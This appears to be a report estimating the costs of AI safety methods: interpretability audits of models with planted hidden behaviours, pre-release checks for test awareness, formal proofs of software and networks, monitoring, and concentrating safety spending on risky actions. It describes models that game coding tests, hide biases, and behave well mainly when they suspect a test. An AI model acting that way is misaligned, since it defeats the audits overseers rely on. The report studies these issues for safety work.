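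Other tools misled the agent. Models under honesty steering often confessed to faults they didn't have, and the agent spent its budget investigating them. When the agent received summaries of conversations between the model and Petri, an automated tester, its success rate fell to 30.9%. Agents that read the summaries questioned the model about a third as often as agents with chat alone. Half of them used their questions to test ideas from the summaries, such as self-preservation, which agents with chat alone almost never raised. They found some of the behaviours Petri had brought out but missed others that agents with chat alone would normally have found.

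Even with good evidence, the agent still had to think of the right explanation. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that recognised the tests. The sparse autoencoder showed features for the input and output formats of programming contests, a strong clue, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code.

In another case, the agent found a bias against AI regulation in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder. The autoencoder's features for regulation and criticism of government prompted the agent to ask about particular laws. But the agent found the same bias in 15 runs by prefilling with a helper, without any access to activations. It found the bias in 14 runs with an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations.

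Closing the gap adds development work. The sparse autoencoder's raw output was too long and noisy for the agent, so the team had to build several stages of filtering. A more capable agent than Haiku 4.5, which was a small model even when the benchmark appeared, might need less help. However, Karvonen and colleagues gave similar tools to three much stronger models, including Claude Opus 4.8, and found that none of the tools helped.

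### Do planted behaviours stand in for natural ones?

Karvonen and colleagues studied behaviours that nobody had planted. In one example, Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a short random-number function in 26 of 30 answers. The function's parameter names caused the mistake, which appeared in only one of 30 answers after the investigator renamed them from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b".

The team collected many such cases and asked an AI agent to predict whether a given edit would change the behaviour. The agent always saw the conversation, and in some runs it could also use a tool that reads activations, up to five times. None of the sparse autoencoders, activation oracles or natural-language autoencoders (which describe an activation in words) improved its predictions. The result held for two audited models in the main test and for a reasoning model. It also held after Claude Fable 5 spent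 a night searching for better prompts and settings for each tool.

This is probably because narrow training leaves an obvious trace. A model trained to keep a secret word often has that word active in its internals even in unrelated conversations, so an auditor only has to look for what doesn't belong. In natural cases, the cause is already in the prompt. The tools usually showed both the cause and the behaviour, but almost never the connection between them. The natural-language autoencoder's output explicitly described a connection for only 0.6% of the edits that mattered.

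Anyone who can run the model can try the edit instead of predicting its effect, so this test is only a stand-in for cases where an explanation can't be checked that way. For example, an auditor who suspects that a model behaves well because it has recognised that it is being tested may have no clean edit to try. Karvonen and colleagues also barred tools that change activations, since using them would come close to running the experiment. Their result is evidence against reading features as a general way to explain behaviour, but weaker evidence about using features to intervene.

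*How to Train Your Model Organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, October 2026) shows that researchers often damage a model when they plant a behaviour in it. The paper re-examined 80 models that other researchers had trained to follow a hidden rule. On a conversation test, they scored 86% as well as the original model. Retraining them with direct preference optimisation (DPO) restored much of what they had lost. The logit lens, a simple tool that translates activations in the middle of a model directly into words, improved more at revealing the hidden rule when a model recovered more of its general abilities.

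Wang and colleagues then planted three medical biases in Llama 3.1 8B, such as recommending lower doses for Asian patients, and audited 163 of the resulting models. Tools that used activations helped with the racial bias, but honesty steering reduced the score for the age bias. The relationship between how much ability a model kept and how easy it was to audit also varied. Models with the racial bias revealed more when they kept more of their medical knowledge, while those with a bias about women revealed less when they kept more of their conversational ability. These are correlations, so something else about the training could explain them.

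The best predictor of success with ordinary questioning was how often the model mentioned the bias in its own reasoning (a correlation of 0.79). This suggests that ordinary questioning would be less likely to find a behaviour that a model has learned not to mention.

An auditor's success rate on planted behaviours doesn't establish how often it would detect real ones. Planted behaviours may be easier to find than real ones because of the traces they leave. Some may also be harder, because the models were deliberately trained not to confess, and a model with a natural fault might not have been. AuditBench's results ranged from 22% to 51% depending on the training method, and that range is a better guide to the uncertainty than any single rate.

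More realistic test models need not cost much more to build. Wang and colleagues recommend using DPO rather than SFT, then averaging the trained weights with the original ones. In one case, a mix of 80% trained and 20% original weights kept the planted behaviour at full strength and recovered some of the lost medical accuracy, with almost no extra computing. The audits were also cheap. For each set of tools, three runs on each of 163 models, at up to 40,000 tokens per run, come to at most 20 million tokens. Generating that many at Olmo 3 Think's speed would take about 72 GPU-hours, or $145.

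### Audits of released models

The most useful published figure for staff time comes from an exercise rather than a model release. In Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), four teams investigated a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that other staff had secretly trained to exploit the errors of reward models, for example by adding chocolate to recipes where it didn't belong. Three teams worked out what was wrong. One researcher on the best-performing team used a sparse autoencoder to find the crucial training data in 90 minutes. At $250 an hour, that time would cost $375.

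That figure is far too low for an audit of a real model. It leaves out building the sparse autoencoder and learning to use it. The teams also knew that something was wrong, and the training data contained documents that explained the fault. A simple search of the data for text about unintended AI behaviour found those documents just as well. The only team without access to the data failed. Unlike the search, the sparse autoencoder could show what inside the model caused a behaviour. Features for reward-model errors were active while the model wrote a recipe that included chocolate, and switching them on and off showed that they caused the model to include it.

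Anthropic has since examined the activations of models it was about to release. The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (September 2025) describes how staff compared an early version of the model with the final one. Features for fake or suspicious content were much more active in the final version during tests of misbehaviour. The staff then suppressed these features and other internal signs that the model might recognise a test.

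Without intervention, the model behaved well in all 100 scenarios that tempted it to misbehave, but it said it suspected a test in more than 80% of them. Suppressing some of the internal features linked to this suspicion made it misbehave in up to 8–9% of scenarios, while suppressing ten random features of the same strength caused no misbehaviour. Suppression had no such effect on a test about financial crimes. Some of the model's good behaviour therefore seems to have depended on recognising tests, although suppressing features can also disrupt a model's reasoning. This result is the strongest case so far for paying for an interpretability audit, because ordinary behavioural tests could not have shown it so directly.

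The computing for these experiments probably cost little. Anthropic lists 14 directions to suppress, besides the ten random ones. Testing all 24 on 100 prompts takes 2,400 answers, or $240 at an assumed 10 cents each. Sparse autoencoders for the model would cost far more, but Anthropic can also use them in other research.

The system card does not give a total for staff time. It mentions "several hours" of reading training transcripts for the behavioural assessment and more than 600 automated investigations by AI agents. Designing the experiments on activations and interpreting the results must have taken much longer. If three people spent two weeks on this, which is a guess, their time cost about $60,000. That is more than 200 times the estimated cost of generating the answers, and it would recur with each major model unless agents took over the work.

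Anthropic recommends making such audits a standard part of safety testing before release. It used sparse autoencoders again in February 2026 to assess Claude Opus 4.6, along with activation oracles and graphs that trace how features influence one another.

Delaying the release could cost more than the staff. If a new model brings in an extra $10 million a month, as assumed earlier, each day of delay costs about $330,000. Auditors can start some of the work early, as Anthropic did when it ran part of its analysis on an earlier version of Sonnet 4.5. But the final model behaved differently in some experiments, so auditors would still have to repeat the most important checks on the model the company intends to release.

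## Formal proofs of software and of neural networks

Formal verification gives stronger evidence than an audit, because a machine-checked proof covers every input in a stated range. Developers can prove properties of the software around a model, such as the sandbox that confines an agent, the check that decides which commands the agent may run, and the program that serves answers to users. They can also try to prove properties of the neural network itself. Both kinds of proof are a fixed cost. AI agents have made software proofs much cheaper, but proofs about networks still cover only small models and narrow properties.

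### Software proofs written by hand

seL4 is a small operating-system kernel, the core program that controls memory and devices and keeps other programs apart. Its developers set out to prove that its C code always does what a precise description says it should. In such a project, people write the argument in a formal language, and a program called a proof assistant checks every step. A reader then has to trust the checker and the statement it proved, but not whoever wrote the proof.

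According to a personal history of the field by Donaldson (2026), a computer scientist at Imperial College London, the kernel has 8,700 lines of C, and the proof that it matches its description has about 165,000 lines, or about 19 for each line of C. The commonly quoted total for the project is about 22 person-years. At the $500,000 per person-year assumed earlier, that would cost $11 million, or about $1,260 per line of C.

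When the team added one feature to the kernel, re-verification took about a person-year. Donaldson also cites a study in which the length of a proof grew with the square of the length of the statement it proved, which suggests that larger systems take disproportionately more work to verify. *A Survey of Security Research for Operating Systems* (Hashimoto, Maeda and colleagues, 2026), a translation of a 2012 Japanese survey, compared three ways to verify an operating system. It rated proof assistants best for the range of properties and worst for cost.

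### An operating system proved by AI agents

In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, MIT researchers Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) verified xv6, a teaching operating system whose kernel has 6,657 lines of C and assembly code. The verification took 102 days, and AI agents did most of the work. The agents wrote about 1.27 million lines of proof for the proof assistant Rocq, or 190 for each line of the kernel.

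The main theorem is about what appears on the screen. If a user types "echo hello world", the machine can print only "hello world" or one of a list of error messages. This requires everything underneath to work, including several processor cores running at once, interrupts from devices and recovery after a power cut. The work uncovered 11 bugs in xv6, one of which could have let a processor run leftover instructions from an earlier program.

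The theorem also covers unverified programs. If a user runs one in a sandbox, it can't alter any files except through those already open to it. This holds for every possible program, including any written by a deceptive AI agent. But the program could still trick a person, because it can print anything on the screen, including a fake prompt that looks like the system's own. The proof also doesn't rule out one program learning another's data.

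Kaashoek and Zeldovich report spending less than $3,000 on Claude subscriptions, plus the cost of several cloud machines. A subscription is a flat fee, so the amount spent is a poor measure of how much computing the work took. The table prices the recorded tokens twice, at Claude Sonnet's rate of $3 per million new input tokens and at Claude Opus 4.5's rate of $5. As before, output costs five times as much as new input, and cached input costs a tenth as much.

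| Tokens | Number | At Sonnet's price | At Opus 4.5's price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 235.3 million | $3,530 | $5,880 |
| New input | 2.5 billion | $7,500 | $12,500 |
| Cached input | 171.8 billion | $51,540 | $85,900 |
| Total | | $62,570 | $104,280 |

Cached input makes up 82% of the bill because each agent rereads its growing transcript at every step, while output makes up less than 6%. About 9% of the sessions are missing from the records. Allowing for them raises the range to roughly $69,000–$115,000, or 23 to 38 times the subscription limit of $3,000. The true figure could be even higher because the researchers used Fable, a more capable and presumably more expensive model, to direct large changes.

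The cloud machines probably cost more than the subscriptions. Four 24-core machines at $1 an hour each, running for all 102 days, would have cost about $10,000. Both the number of machines and the price are guesses.

The largest missing cost is the two researchers' own time. They typed 6,058 prompts, with a median length of 13 words. If each prompt took five minutes, including reading the agents' work, they spent 505 hours, which would cost $126,000 at $250 an hour. If both worked on nothing else for 102 days, their time would have cost about $280,000. On these estimates, the whole project would have cost between $200,000 and $400,000, or $30 to $60 per line of kernel code, which is 20 to 40 times less per line than seL4.

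This ratio is only a rough guide because the two projects proved different things. The xv6 proof covers the machine code and several processor cores. The seL4 developers also had to invent much of their method, while Kaashoek and Zeldovich built on existing tools, including a logic for concurrent programs and an official model of the processor.

The researchers also spent time on work that the agents did badly. When an agent had to choose its own concepts for describing the file system, it reasoned about raw disk contents, and its statements became too long to manage. It finished the proofs after the researchers made it use files and directories instead. Several times an agent spent days adding lemmas without getting closer to its goal, and the researchers had to discard the work. In three cases they needed three attempts. A team without their expertise might not have noticed what was going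 wrong.

Updates are now cheap, at an average of about $200 each under the same assumptions about tokens and human time. The researchers moved the proof to a new version of the xv6 source 26 times and could measure the effort for 25 of these. The median update took 35 minutes of agent time and two prompts, and all 25 together took 39.5 hours and 157 prompts. Most of the changes only moved addresses around, so they were much simpler than the new feature that took the seL4 team a person-year. The longest update, for a change that added a new check to the source code, took 12.2 hours.

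### What smaller programs cost

*Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on 43 smaller code repositories, ranging from a calendar library to parts of a cryptographic protocol. Each repository came with a list of properties, 2,705 in all. An agent had 90 minutes to write the code and prove every property in the proof assistant Lean.

| Model | Total spent | Repositories fully verified | Cost per verified repository | Cost per property proved |
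|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, highest reasoning effort | $2,865 | 27 | $106 | $1.21 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $1,983 | 8 | $248 | $1.23 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | $633 | 2 | $317 | $0.50 |
| GPT-5.5, medium reasoning effort | $928 | 2 | $464 | $0.53 |

In a second test, the agents received finished code and only had to prove it correct. Across both tests, each verified repository cost $106 to $119 with the strongest configuration and $182 to $464 with the others, including money spent on failures. The configurations that proved individual properties most cheaply rarely finished a whole repository. A serious bug can remain if even one property is unproved, so the cost per fully verified repository is the better measure.

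These figures are approximate because Ye and colleagues recorded the cost of only 121 of their 344 runs. The others hit the time limit before reporting their usage, so the team estimated their cost from their running time.

The $106 is also the price of the easier jobs. Every configuration failed on ten repositories in both tests, and those attempts used 23% of the money. In one of these repositories, a library for real-number mathematics, no agent proved any of the 82 properties. A longer time limit or a newer model would probably help, since the agents on the xv6 project worked for more than 2,000 hours.

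Making code easier to prove correct can also make it slower. One task was to assign workers to jobs at the lowest total cost. The original code used an efficient but intricate method, and three of the four configurations replaced it with a program that tries every possible assignment. The proof is much easier, but with 20 workers the program would have to try 2.4 × 10¹⁸ assignments. The properties did not cover speed, so the agents had done what the task required.

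Nobody has a reliable figure for how much proof adds to the cost of writing software. Hickey (2026), in *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon*, tried to measure this while directing agents that wrote and proved a compiler, other software and part of a chip design. He withdrew the resulting ratio the same day because a second run changed it by a factor of 52.

### Why the specification is a separate cost

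A proof shows only that a program meets its specification, the formal statement of what it should do. One of Vero's examples is a bank ledger with the property that a new account has a balance of zero. A program that also emptied every other account would satisfy that property. Someone has to notice the gap and add a second property, which, as Donaldson points out, a proof checker cannot do.

Preparing each Vero repository took a person between several hours and a few days, plus about $60 of model use. At $250 an hour, the labor would cost between $1,000 for four hours and $6,000 for three working days, so preparation cost roughly 10 to 60 times as much as the $106 proof. Preparation included choosing the code and checking its translation into Lean, and a company verifying its own software would have to do similar work.

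Thirty-eight of the specifications still had defects after people had reviewed them. In one case, a property required a program that decodes text to accept the equals sign as padding, while another required it to reject every character in a range that included the equals sign, so no program could satisfy both. Ye and colleagues found such errors by letting agents prove that a specification was impossible to satisfy or that the reference code violated it.

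Two agents did this auditing. One found 33 of the defects and the other 30, with 25 in common. If they had searched independently, the estimated total would be 33 × 30 / 25, or about 40, so they would have missed only one or two. But they probably tended to overlook the same defects, which would make the true total higher. The method also can't detect a specification that is consistent but doesn't match what its author intended.

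Agents can make such mistakes themselves. Late in the xv6 project, Kaashoek and Zeldovich asked an agent to file the notes on finished work. It replied that one part was unfinished. The crash-recovery theorem assumed that the machine restarted with a brand-new disk, so it did not cover files saved before the crash. The agent had mentioned this in its notes, but in a long list that the researchers had not read in full.

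Someone who wants to rely on the final xv6 theorem has to understand 4,627 lines of definitions and about 21,000 lines that describe the processor. Reading the definitions alone would take 46 hours and cost about $11,600 at 100 lines an hour, which is a guess. They don't have to read the 1.27 million lines of proof, because Rocq can recheck them in about 81 minutes on one 24-core machine, for less than $2.

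The description of the hardware also has to be right. Kaashoek and Zeldovich ran 77 tests to compare their description with an emulator, a circuit board and a simulated processor, and found 35 discrepancies.

In Hickey's project, agents wrote all the proofs, while he decided what he wanted and read the statements they had proved. Over a measured period of just under five days, he spent about 37 hours on the project, which would cost $9,300. His agents produced 28 million output tokens in that period. If their mix of tokens was the same as in the xv6 project, the agents would have cost $7,500 at Sonnet's prices.

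### Proving that a network's answer will not change

For neural networks, the property that researchers check most often is local robustness. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, define it for a classifier. If the network correctly puts an input x₀ in class c, it must also put in class c every input x for which

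‖x − x₀‖ ≤ ε,

where ε sets how far the input may move. For an image, ε = 1/255 typically lets each colour value change by one step of brightness. A small image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 such values, so up to 3^3,072 images lie within that distance, a number with 1,466 digits. No test can try them all. Adversarial training can make a network more robust, but its results are only success rates against the attacks that researchers tried.

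Bound propagation covers all these inputs in one calculation. The simplest version computes the lowest and highest value each neuron could take, layer by layer through to the output. It is fast, but it treats neurons as independent even when they depend on the same inputs, so the ranges become much too wide. A better version keeps track of these dependencies by bounding each neuron's value above and below with linear functions of the input. The verifier has proved the property if class c stays ahead even in the worst case the bounds allow; otherwise, the property may or may not hold.

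The two versions can give very different bounds. Vorobyov and Ilyushin split the calculation for a six-layer classifier of handwritten digits between two chips, and in some places used the simple ranges instead of straight lines. The lower bounds moved by up to 792 and the upper bounds by up to 750.

When the bounds are too loose, branch-and-bound divides the problem into cases and calculates tighter bounds for each. Most networks that researchers verify use ReLU neurons, which leave positive inputs unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. Each case specifies whether a particular neuron's input is positive or negative, which makes that neuron exactly linear within the case.

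### Why exact checking can grow exponentially

A network with three inputs and eight ReLU neurons is enough to show the difficulty. Each input lies between −1 and 1, and the output is

y = |x₁| + |x₂| + |x₃| − |3x₁ + 5x₂ + 7x₃|.

Each absolute value takes two neurons, since |t| = ReLU(t) + ReLU(−t). Suppose a verifier has to prove that y is always less than 3.

The first three terms add up to 3 only if every input is exactly 1 or −1. For y to reach 3, the last term must also be zero. Meeting both conditions would require dividing the numbers 3, 5 and 7 into two groups with equal sums, which is impossible because their total is odd. The property is therefore true, and the highest value of y is 2.8, at x = (1, 0.8, −1).

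Bound propagation can't show this by itself. With simple ranges, each of the six neurons in the first three terms can reach 1, so the bound is 6. Bounding each neuron with a straight line gives a tighter result. When t lies between −1 and 1, ReLU(t) is at most (t + 1)/2 and ReLU(−t) is at most (1 − t)/2, and these two limits add up to 1. The bound for the network is then exactly 3, which is just too high.

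Branch-and-bound has to split the problem by the signs of the three inputs, which gives 2³ = 8 cases, each easy to check. If x₁ and x₂ are both positive, straight lines already give a bound of 2.8, so the verifier needn't split on the sign of x₃. The same is true if both are negative, which leaves six cases.

A network of the same design with 20 inputs has about a million combinations of signs, and one with 100 inputs has about 10³⁰. Checking a network of this design amounts to deciding whether a list of whole numbers can be divided into two groups with equal sums. This problem is NP-complete, and nobody knows a method that solves it quickly for every list. Real networks are often much easier to check than the worst case, because many neurons can't change sign within the range that the verifier has to cover, but this isn't guaranteed.

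### What verifiers can handle

Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, describe an annual contest between verification tools. The table lists four of its 25 sets of problems.

| Problem set | Parameters | Input values | What the tools have to prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 | Correct advice over ranges of flight conditions |
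| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | Same class after a small change to any pixels |
| Image classifiers for CIFAR-100 | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | Same class after a small change |
| VGG-16, an image classifier | 138 million | 150,528 | Same class after a change to between one pixel value and all of them |

VGG-16 was the largest network entered, but its inclusion does not show that any tool proved a difficult property of it. A property that lets a single pixel value change is far easier to prove than one that lets all 150,528 change. Vorobyov and Ilyushin report a complete proof for one property of a large CIFAR-100 classifier from the 2024 contest. They also ran bound propagation on a network with about a billion parameters, but it had a single hidden layer, and they were measuring memory use rather than proving robustness.

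The organisers let the tools run for at most six hours on each set of problems. Each team could choose a cloud machine with either one graphics chip (16 or 24 gigabytes of memory) or 64 virtual processor cores. At about $2.50 an hour, six hours cost $15. Each vision transformer problem had a limit of 100 seconds, so it cost at most about 7 cents. Money is therefore not the main obstacle. If every two-way split doubled the work, a budget a thousand times larger would allow only about ten more splits.

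The vision transformers were far simpler than ordinary ones. They had only two or three layers, and their designers had replaced one standard component to make them easier to verify. They classified about 60% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly, while ordinary networks exceed 95%. Part of that gap comes from their small size and part presumably from training them to be robust, so a network that is easy to verify can be much less accurate than an ordinary one.

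A result from these tools is also weaker evidence than a proof that Lean or Rocq has checked. The organisers often don't know the right answer to a problem. If two tools disagree, the one that reports a violation must produce an input that shows it. But if a tool wrongly reports a proof and no other tool finds a violation, the error can go unnoticed. A wrong answer loses 150 points and a correct one earns 10, which at least discourages guessing.

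### From image classifiers to language models

Attention makes language models harder to verify. It compares a query from the current token with a key from each earlier token to determine how much each token counts. Ataei (2026) proves in *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* that finding the worst case for a single attention head is NP-hard when the query and the tokens can all vary, even with only two tokens. If the query is fixed, a fast exact method exists.

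Ataei also computed bounds for all 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019. The bounds were typically 4 to 20 times tighter than those from straight-line bound propagation. Each one limits how far a single head's output can move in a chosen direction when its inputs shift slightly, but none covers the whole model or the text it generates.

Size adds to the problem. A model with a trillion parameters would be about 7,000 times as large as VGG-16 and 13 million times as large as the biggest of the contest's small vision transformers. Memory becomes a limit well before that size, because standard verifiers must fit the network and its bounds on one chip. Vorobyov and Ilyushin nearly halved the memory needed per chip by using two chips, but the bounds became looser in deeper networks. A second method kept the bounds exact and cut peak memory by 34–39%.

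Even a verifier with unlimited compute would need a property to prove, and nobody has a formula for "does not help to build a weapon". A developer could require that a classifier's score stay below a threshold, but the guarantee would be only as accurate as the classifier. Local robustness doesn't fit prompts well either. If an attacker may replace each of 20 words with any of five synonyms, there are 3.7 × 10¹⁵ versions of one request. A proof for all of them would still not cover a jailbreak that reworded the whole request.

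No published proof appears to cover a safety property of a frontier model's behaviour, and the fall in the cost of software proofs gives little reason to expect one soon. Programmers usually have reasons for thinking their code works, and an AI agent can turn those reasons into a formal argument. Training leaves no comparable explanation of why a network's weights work. Donaldson expects AI to help less with automatic verification, which is limited by the number of cases to check, though AI may speed up research on better algorithms.

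The algorithms are improving. The team that won the 2025 contest reports that a new technique more than halved running time on some problems in which a network controls a machine. If each split doubles the number of cases, halving the running time allows one more split in the same time.

Work on the software that runs frontier models is more promising. Donaldson and colleagues in London and Lausanne have begun a project called Keystone, which will use AI agents to build and verify a program that serves language models. They want to show that the program computes exactly the next token that the model's weights define, despite the shortcuts that make serving fast. They are also concerned about failures that expose one customer's queries to another. A complete proof would guarantee that users receive the model's true output, but not that the output is safe.

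## The costs combined for one hypothetical service

The published overheads cannot be added directly because each is a share of something different, so this section puts them on a common scale by applying them all to one hypothetical service. Its developer pretrains a model with 100 billion active parameters on 10 trillion tokens, which takes 6 × 10²⁴ FLOPs by the 6N rule. The model then processes 50 trillion tokens for customers, which takes 10²⁵ FLOPs by the 2N rule. At the average length Anthropic measured on its chat service, those tokens make up about 2.5 billion exchanges.

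### The budget in FLOPs

The budget sets preference training at 1.6% of pretraining compute, the same share as for InstructGPT, and adversarial training at three times that. A suite of interpretability tools takes 15% of pretraining compute, the share Google reported for Gemma Scope. Monitoring adds 1% to the compute for serving if it matches Anthropic's newer classifiers, 23.7% if it matches the older ones, and 100% if a second model of the same size processes everything the first one does.

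| Item | FLOPs (10²⁴) | Share of total, monitoring at 1% | At 23.7% | At 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 6.0 | 34.5% | 30.5% | 22.0% |
| Preference training | 0.096 | 0.6% | 0.5% | 0.4% |
| Serving | 10.0 | 57.5% | 50.9% | 36.7% |
| Adversarial training | 0.288 | 1.7% | 1.5% | 1.1% |
| Interpretability suite | 0.9 | 5.2% | 4.6% | 3.3% |
| Monitoring | 0.1, 2.37 or 10.0 | 0.6% | 12.1% | 36.7% |
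| Total | 17.4, 19.7 or 27.3 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The first three rows make up the standard service, which takes 1.61 × 10²⁵ FLOPs. The worst-case methods add 8% to that with the monitoring option that uses the least compute, 22% with the middle option and 70% with the one that uses the most. The table has no row for behavioural tests, which the developer would run in any case.

At the chip speed and rental price assumed earlier, 10²⁴ FLOPs cost about $1.4 million. Adversarial training would cost $400,000, the interpretability suite $1.25 million, and monitoring between $140,000 and $14 million. Serving would cost $14 million, but customers would pay about $168 million for the same tokens at Claude Sonnet's list prices. Part of that gap is profit and other expenses, and part arises because chips work much less efficiently when generating answers token by token than when training a model.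 Serving, and any monitoring that scales with it, therefore probably makes up a larger share of the total when measured in dollars than in FLOPs.

### Costs that don't convert to FLOPs

| Cost | Source of the cost | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | A small model that approves each action | About 80 seconds in a 50-step session |
| Refusals | Anthropic's final classifier system, at 0.05% | Up to 1.25 million exchanges |
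| Refusals | Anthropic's first lower-overhead system, at 0.38% | 9.5 million exchanges |
| Refusals | MixAT on a 32-billion-parameter model | Harmless but suspicious-looking requests answered: 99% before, 47% after |
| Staff time | Developing the final classifiers | About 7 person-years (a guess) |
| Staff time | Examining activations before a release | About 6 person-weeks (a guess) |
| Proof | A small operating-system kernel | 102 days and $200,000–$400,000 |

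If these refusals were given a price, the total would depend mostly on the price chosen. If each refusal cost the company a dollar in lost business, 1.25 million of them would cost nine times as much as the compute for 1% monitoring. At a cent each, they would cost less than a tenth as much as that compute. The MixAT figure can't be scaled up to the service because it comes from a test of suspicious-looking requests.

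### Serving ten times less or ten times more

The compute needed for pretraining, adversarial training and the interpretability suite doesn't depend on how many people use the model. The next table shows how much the worst-case methods add to the standard service's compute at three serving volumes.

| Tokens served | Monitoring at 1% | At 23.7% | At 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 trillion | 17% | 20% | 31% |
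| 50 trillion | 8% | 22% | 70% |
| 500 trillion | 2% | 23% | 95% |

Adversarial training and the interpretability suite together add 19.5% to the compute for training, while monitoring adds a separate percentage to the compute for serving. The overall overhead is the average of these two percentages, weighted by the compute used for training and for serving. It starts near 19.5% for a little-used model and approaches the monitoring percentage as use grows. When monitoring adds 23.7%, usage has little effect on the overall overhead because the two percentages are close.

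Monitoring becomes more expensive than the fixed methods at about 6 trillion tokens if it costs 100% as much as serving, at 25 trillion if it costs 23.7% as much, and only at 594 trillion if it costs 1% as much. A developer with a cheap monitor and a modest number of users would therefore save more by trimming its interpretability suite than by making the monitor cheaper.

OpenAI's compute spending gives some idea of which volume is realistic. Epoch AI cites press reports that OpenAI spent $3 billion on compute for training in 2024, $1.8 billion on inference and $1 billion on research. Epoch AI estimates that by 2025 OpenAI split its compute roughly evenly between inference and research and development. Serving already takes 62% of the standard budget in the middle row, but that budget leaves out experiments and failed runs.

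Those are a large omission. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* compares what two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, told investors they had spent on compute with the estimated cost of training the models they released. If final runs make up 10–23% of research and development compute, the range that Denain and Wu estimated, the hypothetical developer would use 2.7 to 6.1 × 10²⁵ FLOPs before serving any users. If it then used the same amount of compute for serving, it would serve about 130 to 300 trillion tokens. At that volume, monitoring at 23.7% would use several times as much compute as the fixed methods, while monitoring at 1% would still use less. The estimate mixes figures from different companies, so it is only a rough guide.

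### Which inputs are stretched furthest

Ouyang and colleagues measured the 1.6% on InstructGPT, a 175-billion-parameter model pretrained on only 300 billion tokens. The hypothetical model is pretrained on 33 times as much text, so the same preference training would take about 0.05% of its pretraining compute. Using 1.6% therefore assumes about 32 times as much preference training as InstructGPT had. That is plausible because post-training has grown so much, though most of the growth was meant to improve capability. Raising preference training to 10% of pretraining compute, as at DeepSeek, would add only 3% to the standard budget. But adversarial training is set at three times preference training, so it would rise to 1.8 × 10²⁴ FLOPs, twice as much as the interpretability suite.

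The threefold multiple for adversarial training is the weakest input. Multiples from published results range from about 1.2, for MixAT compared with training on paraphrases, to 11, for a ten-step search on every example. The largest model in those studies had 32 billion parameters. If compute grows in proportion to model size, the hypothetical model would need about 33 GPU-hours with MixAT and up to 9,600 with AdvGame. The budgeted 200,000 GPU-hours is probably far more than today's methods need.

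Gemma Scope's 15% figure comes from a model with 9 billion parameters and is unlikely to hold exactly for a model eleven times larger. Suppose the larger model has 90 layers and a width of 10,000. Covering every layer with sparse autoencoders that have as many features as Google's would take about 6% of pretraining compute. If the number of features must also grow with the width, the share rises to about 18%. A single autoencoder for one audit would take about 0.04%.

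If AdvGame replaces the threefold multiple and one autoencoder replaces the suite, the fixed worst-case methods add 0.1% to the standard budget instead of 7.4%.

The monitoring rates come from large commercial services, so they need less extrapolation across model sizes, but they depend on the traffic and on the price of the guarded model. The 100% figure is a simple FLOP count. In the earlier coding-agent example, one review by an equally large model adds only 26% at list prices.

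### Paying more for a few actions

The estimate so far assumes that every token is handled the same way. A developer could instead reserve expensive measures, such as a more carefully vetted model or several independent reviews, for the few actions that could do the most damage.

Let an ordinary action cost 1. If a share f of actions costs m times as much and the rest cost the usual amount, the average cost is

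(1 − f) × 1 + f × m = 1 + f × (m − 1),

so the blended overhead is f × (m − 1). With f = 1% and m = 10, it is 9%. With f = 1% and m = 100, it is 99%, which nearly doubles the bill. For the invented service, these come to 9 × 10²³ and 9.9 × 10²⁴ FLOPs. The second is almost as much as monitoring everything at 100%.

The formula assumes that all actions initially cost the same. If they don't, f has to be the risky tasks' share of spending. At m = 100, risky tasks that make up 0.1% of actions but use 1% of the tokens would increase spending by 99%, ten times the 9.9% calculated from their share of actions.

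In *Can the Safety Tax Be Highly Concentrated?*, Gooen (2026) uses this arithmetic to answer a common objection to expensive safety methods, that competitors who skip them will charge less. People who raise it usually assume that a developer pays the extra cost on every action. Gooen thinks that catastrophic risk comes from under 1% of tasks, so a developer could get much or most of the available safety by treating only those tasks differently. Making 0.1% of actions cost 100 times as much adds roughly 10% to the total cost. If he is right, research on methods that cost 10 or 100 times the normal amount is worth doing even though they are too expensive to use everywhere.

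Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) gives some evidence of how rare dangerous actions are. It examined about a million actions by customers' agents and found that 0.8% appeared irreversible. Using that as f gives an overhead of 7% at m = 10 and 79% at m = 100. But an irreversible action can be far from catastrophic, as in Anthropic's example of an email to a customer. A reversible action can also be dangerous, since a developer can undo a change that plants a flaw in a program only after someone notices it. Claude labelled each action separately, so a harmful plan spread over several steps could look harmless. Nearly half of the actions were software engineering, and the irreversible share could rise as agents move into fields such as medicine and finance.

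### Finding the dangerous actions

Gooen acknowledges that his argument fails if risk is spread widely across tasks, though he doesn't expect this. A commenter asked "Top n% of what?" and suggested risk or model capability as possible answers. Gooen replied that he meant tasks where mistakes are very damaging, such as work on a production database. Database work is easy to classify, but someone still has to sort all the other actions, and the 10% doesn't include the cost of that sorting.

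Sorting adds two terms to the formula. Let r be the share of actions that really are dangerous, h the share of those that the screen catches, a the share of harmless actions it flags by mistake, and c the cost of screening an average action. The overhead becomes

c + (h × r + a × (1 − r)) × (m − 1).

When r is small, the false alarms usually dominate. The table shows by how much, using two sets of published error rates. One is for the reviewer in Claude Code's auto mode. The other is from *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, in which McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes on Llama 3.3 70B to recognise conversations where a bad answer could do serious harm. The table assumes that 0.1% of actions are dangerous and that special handling costs 100 times the normal amount, and it leaves out c.

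| Screen | Dangerous actions caught | Harmless actions flagged | Overhead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 100% | 0% | 10% |
| Auto mode, both stages | 83% | 0.4% | 48% |
| Auto mode, first stage only | 93% | 8.5% | 850% |
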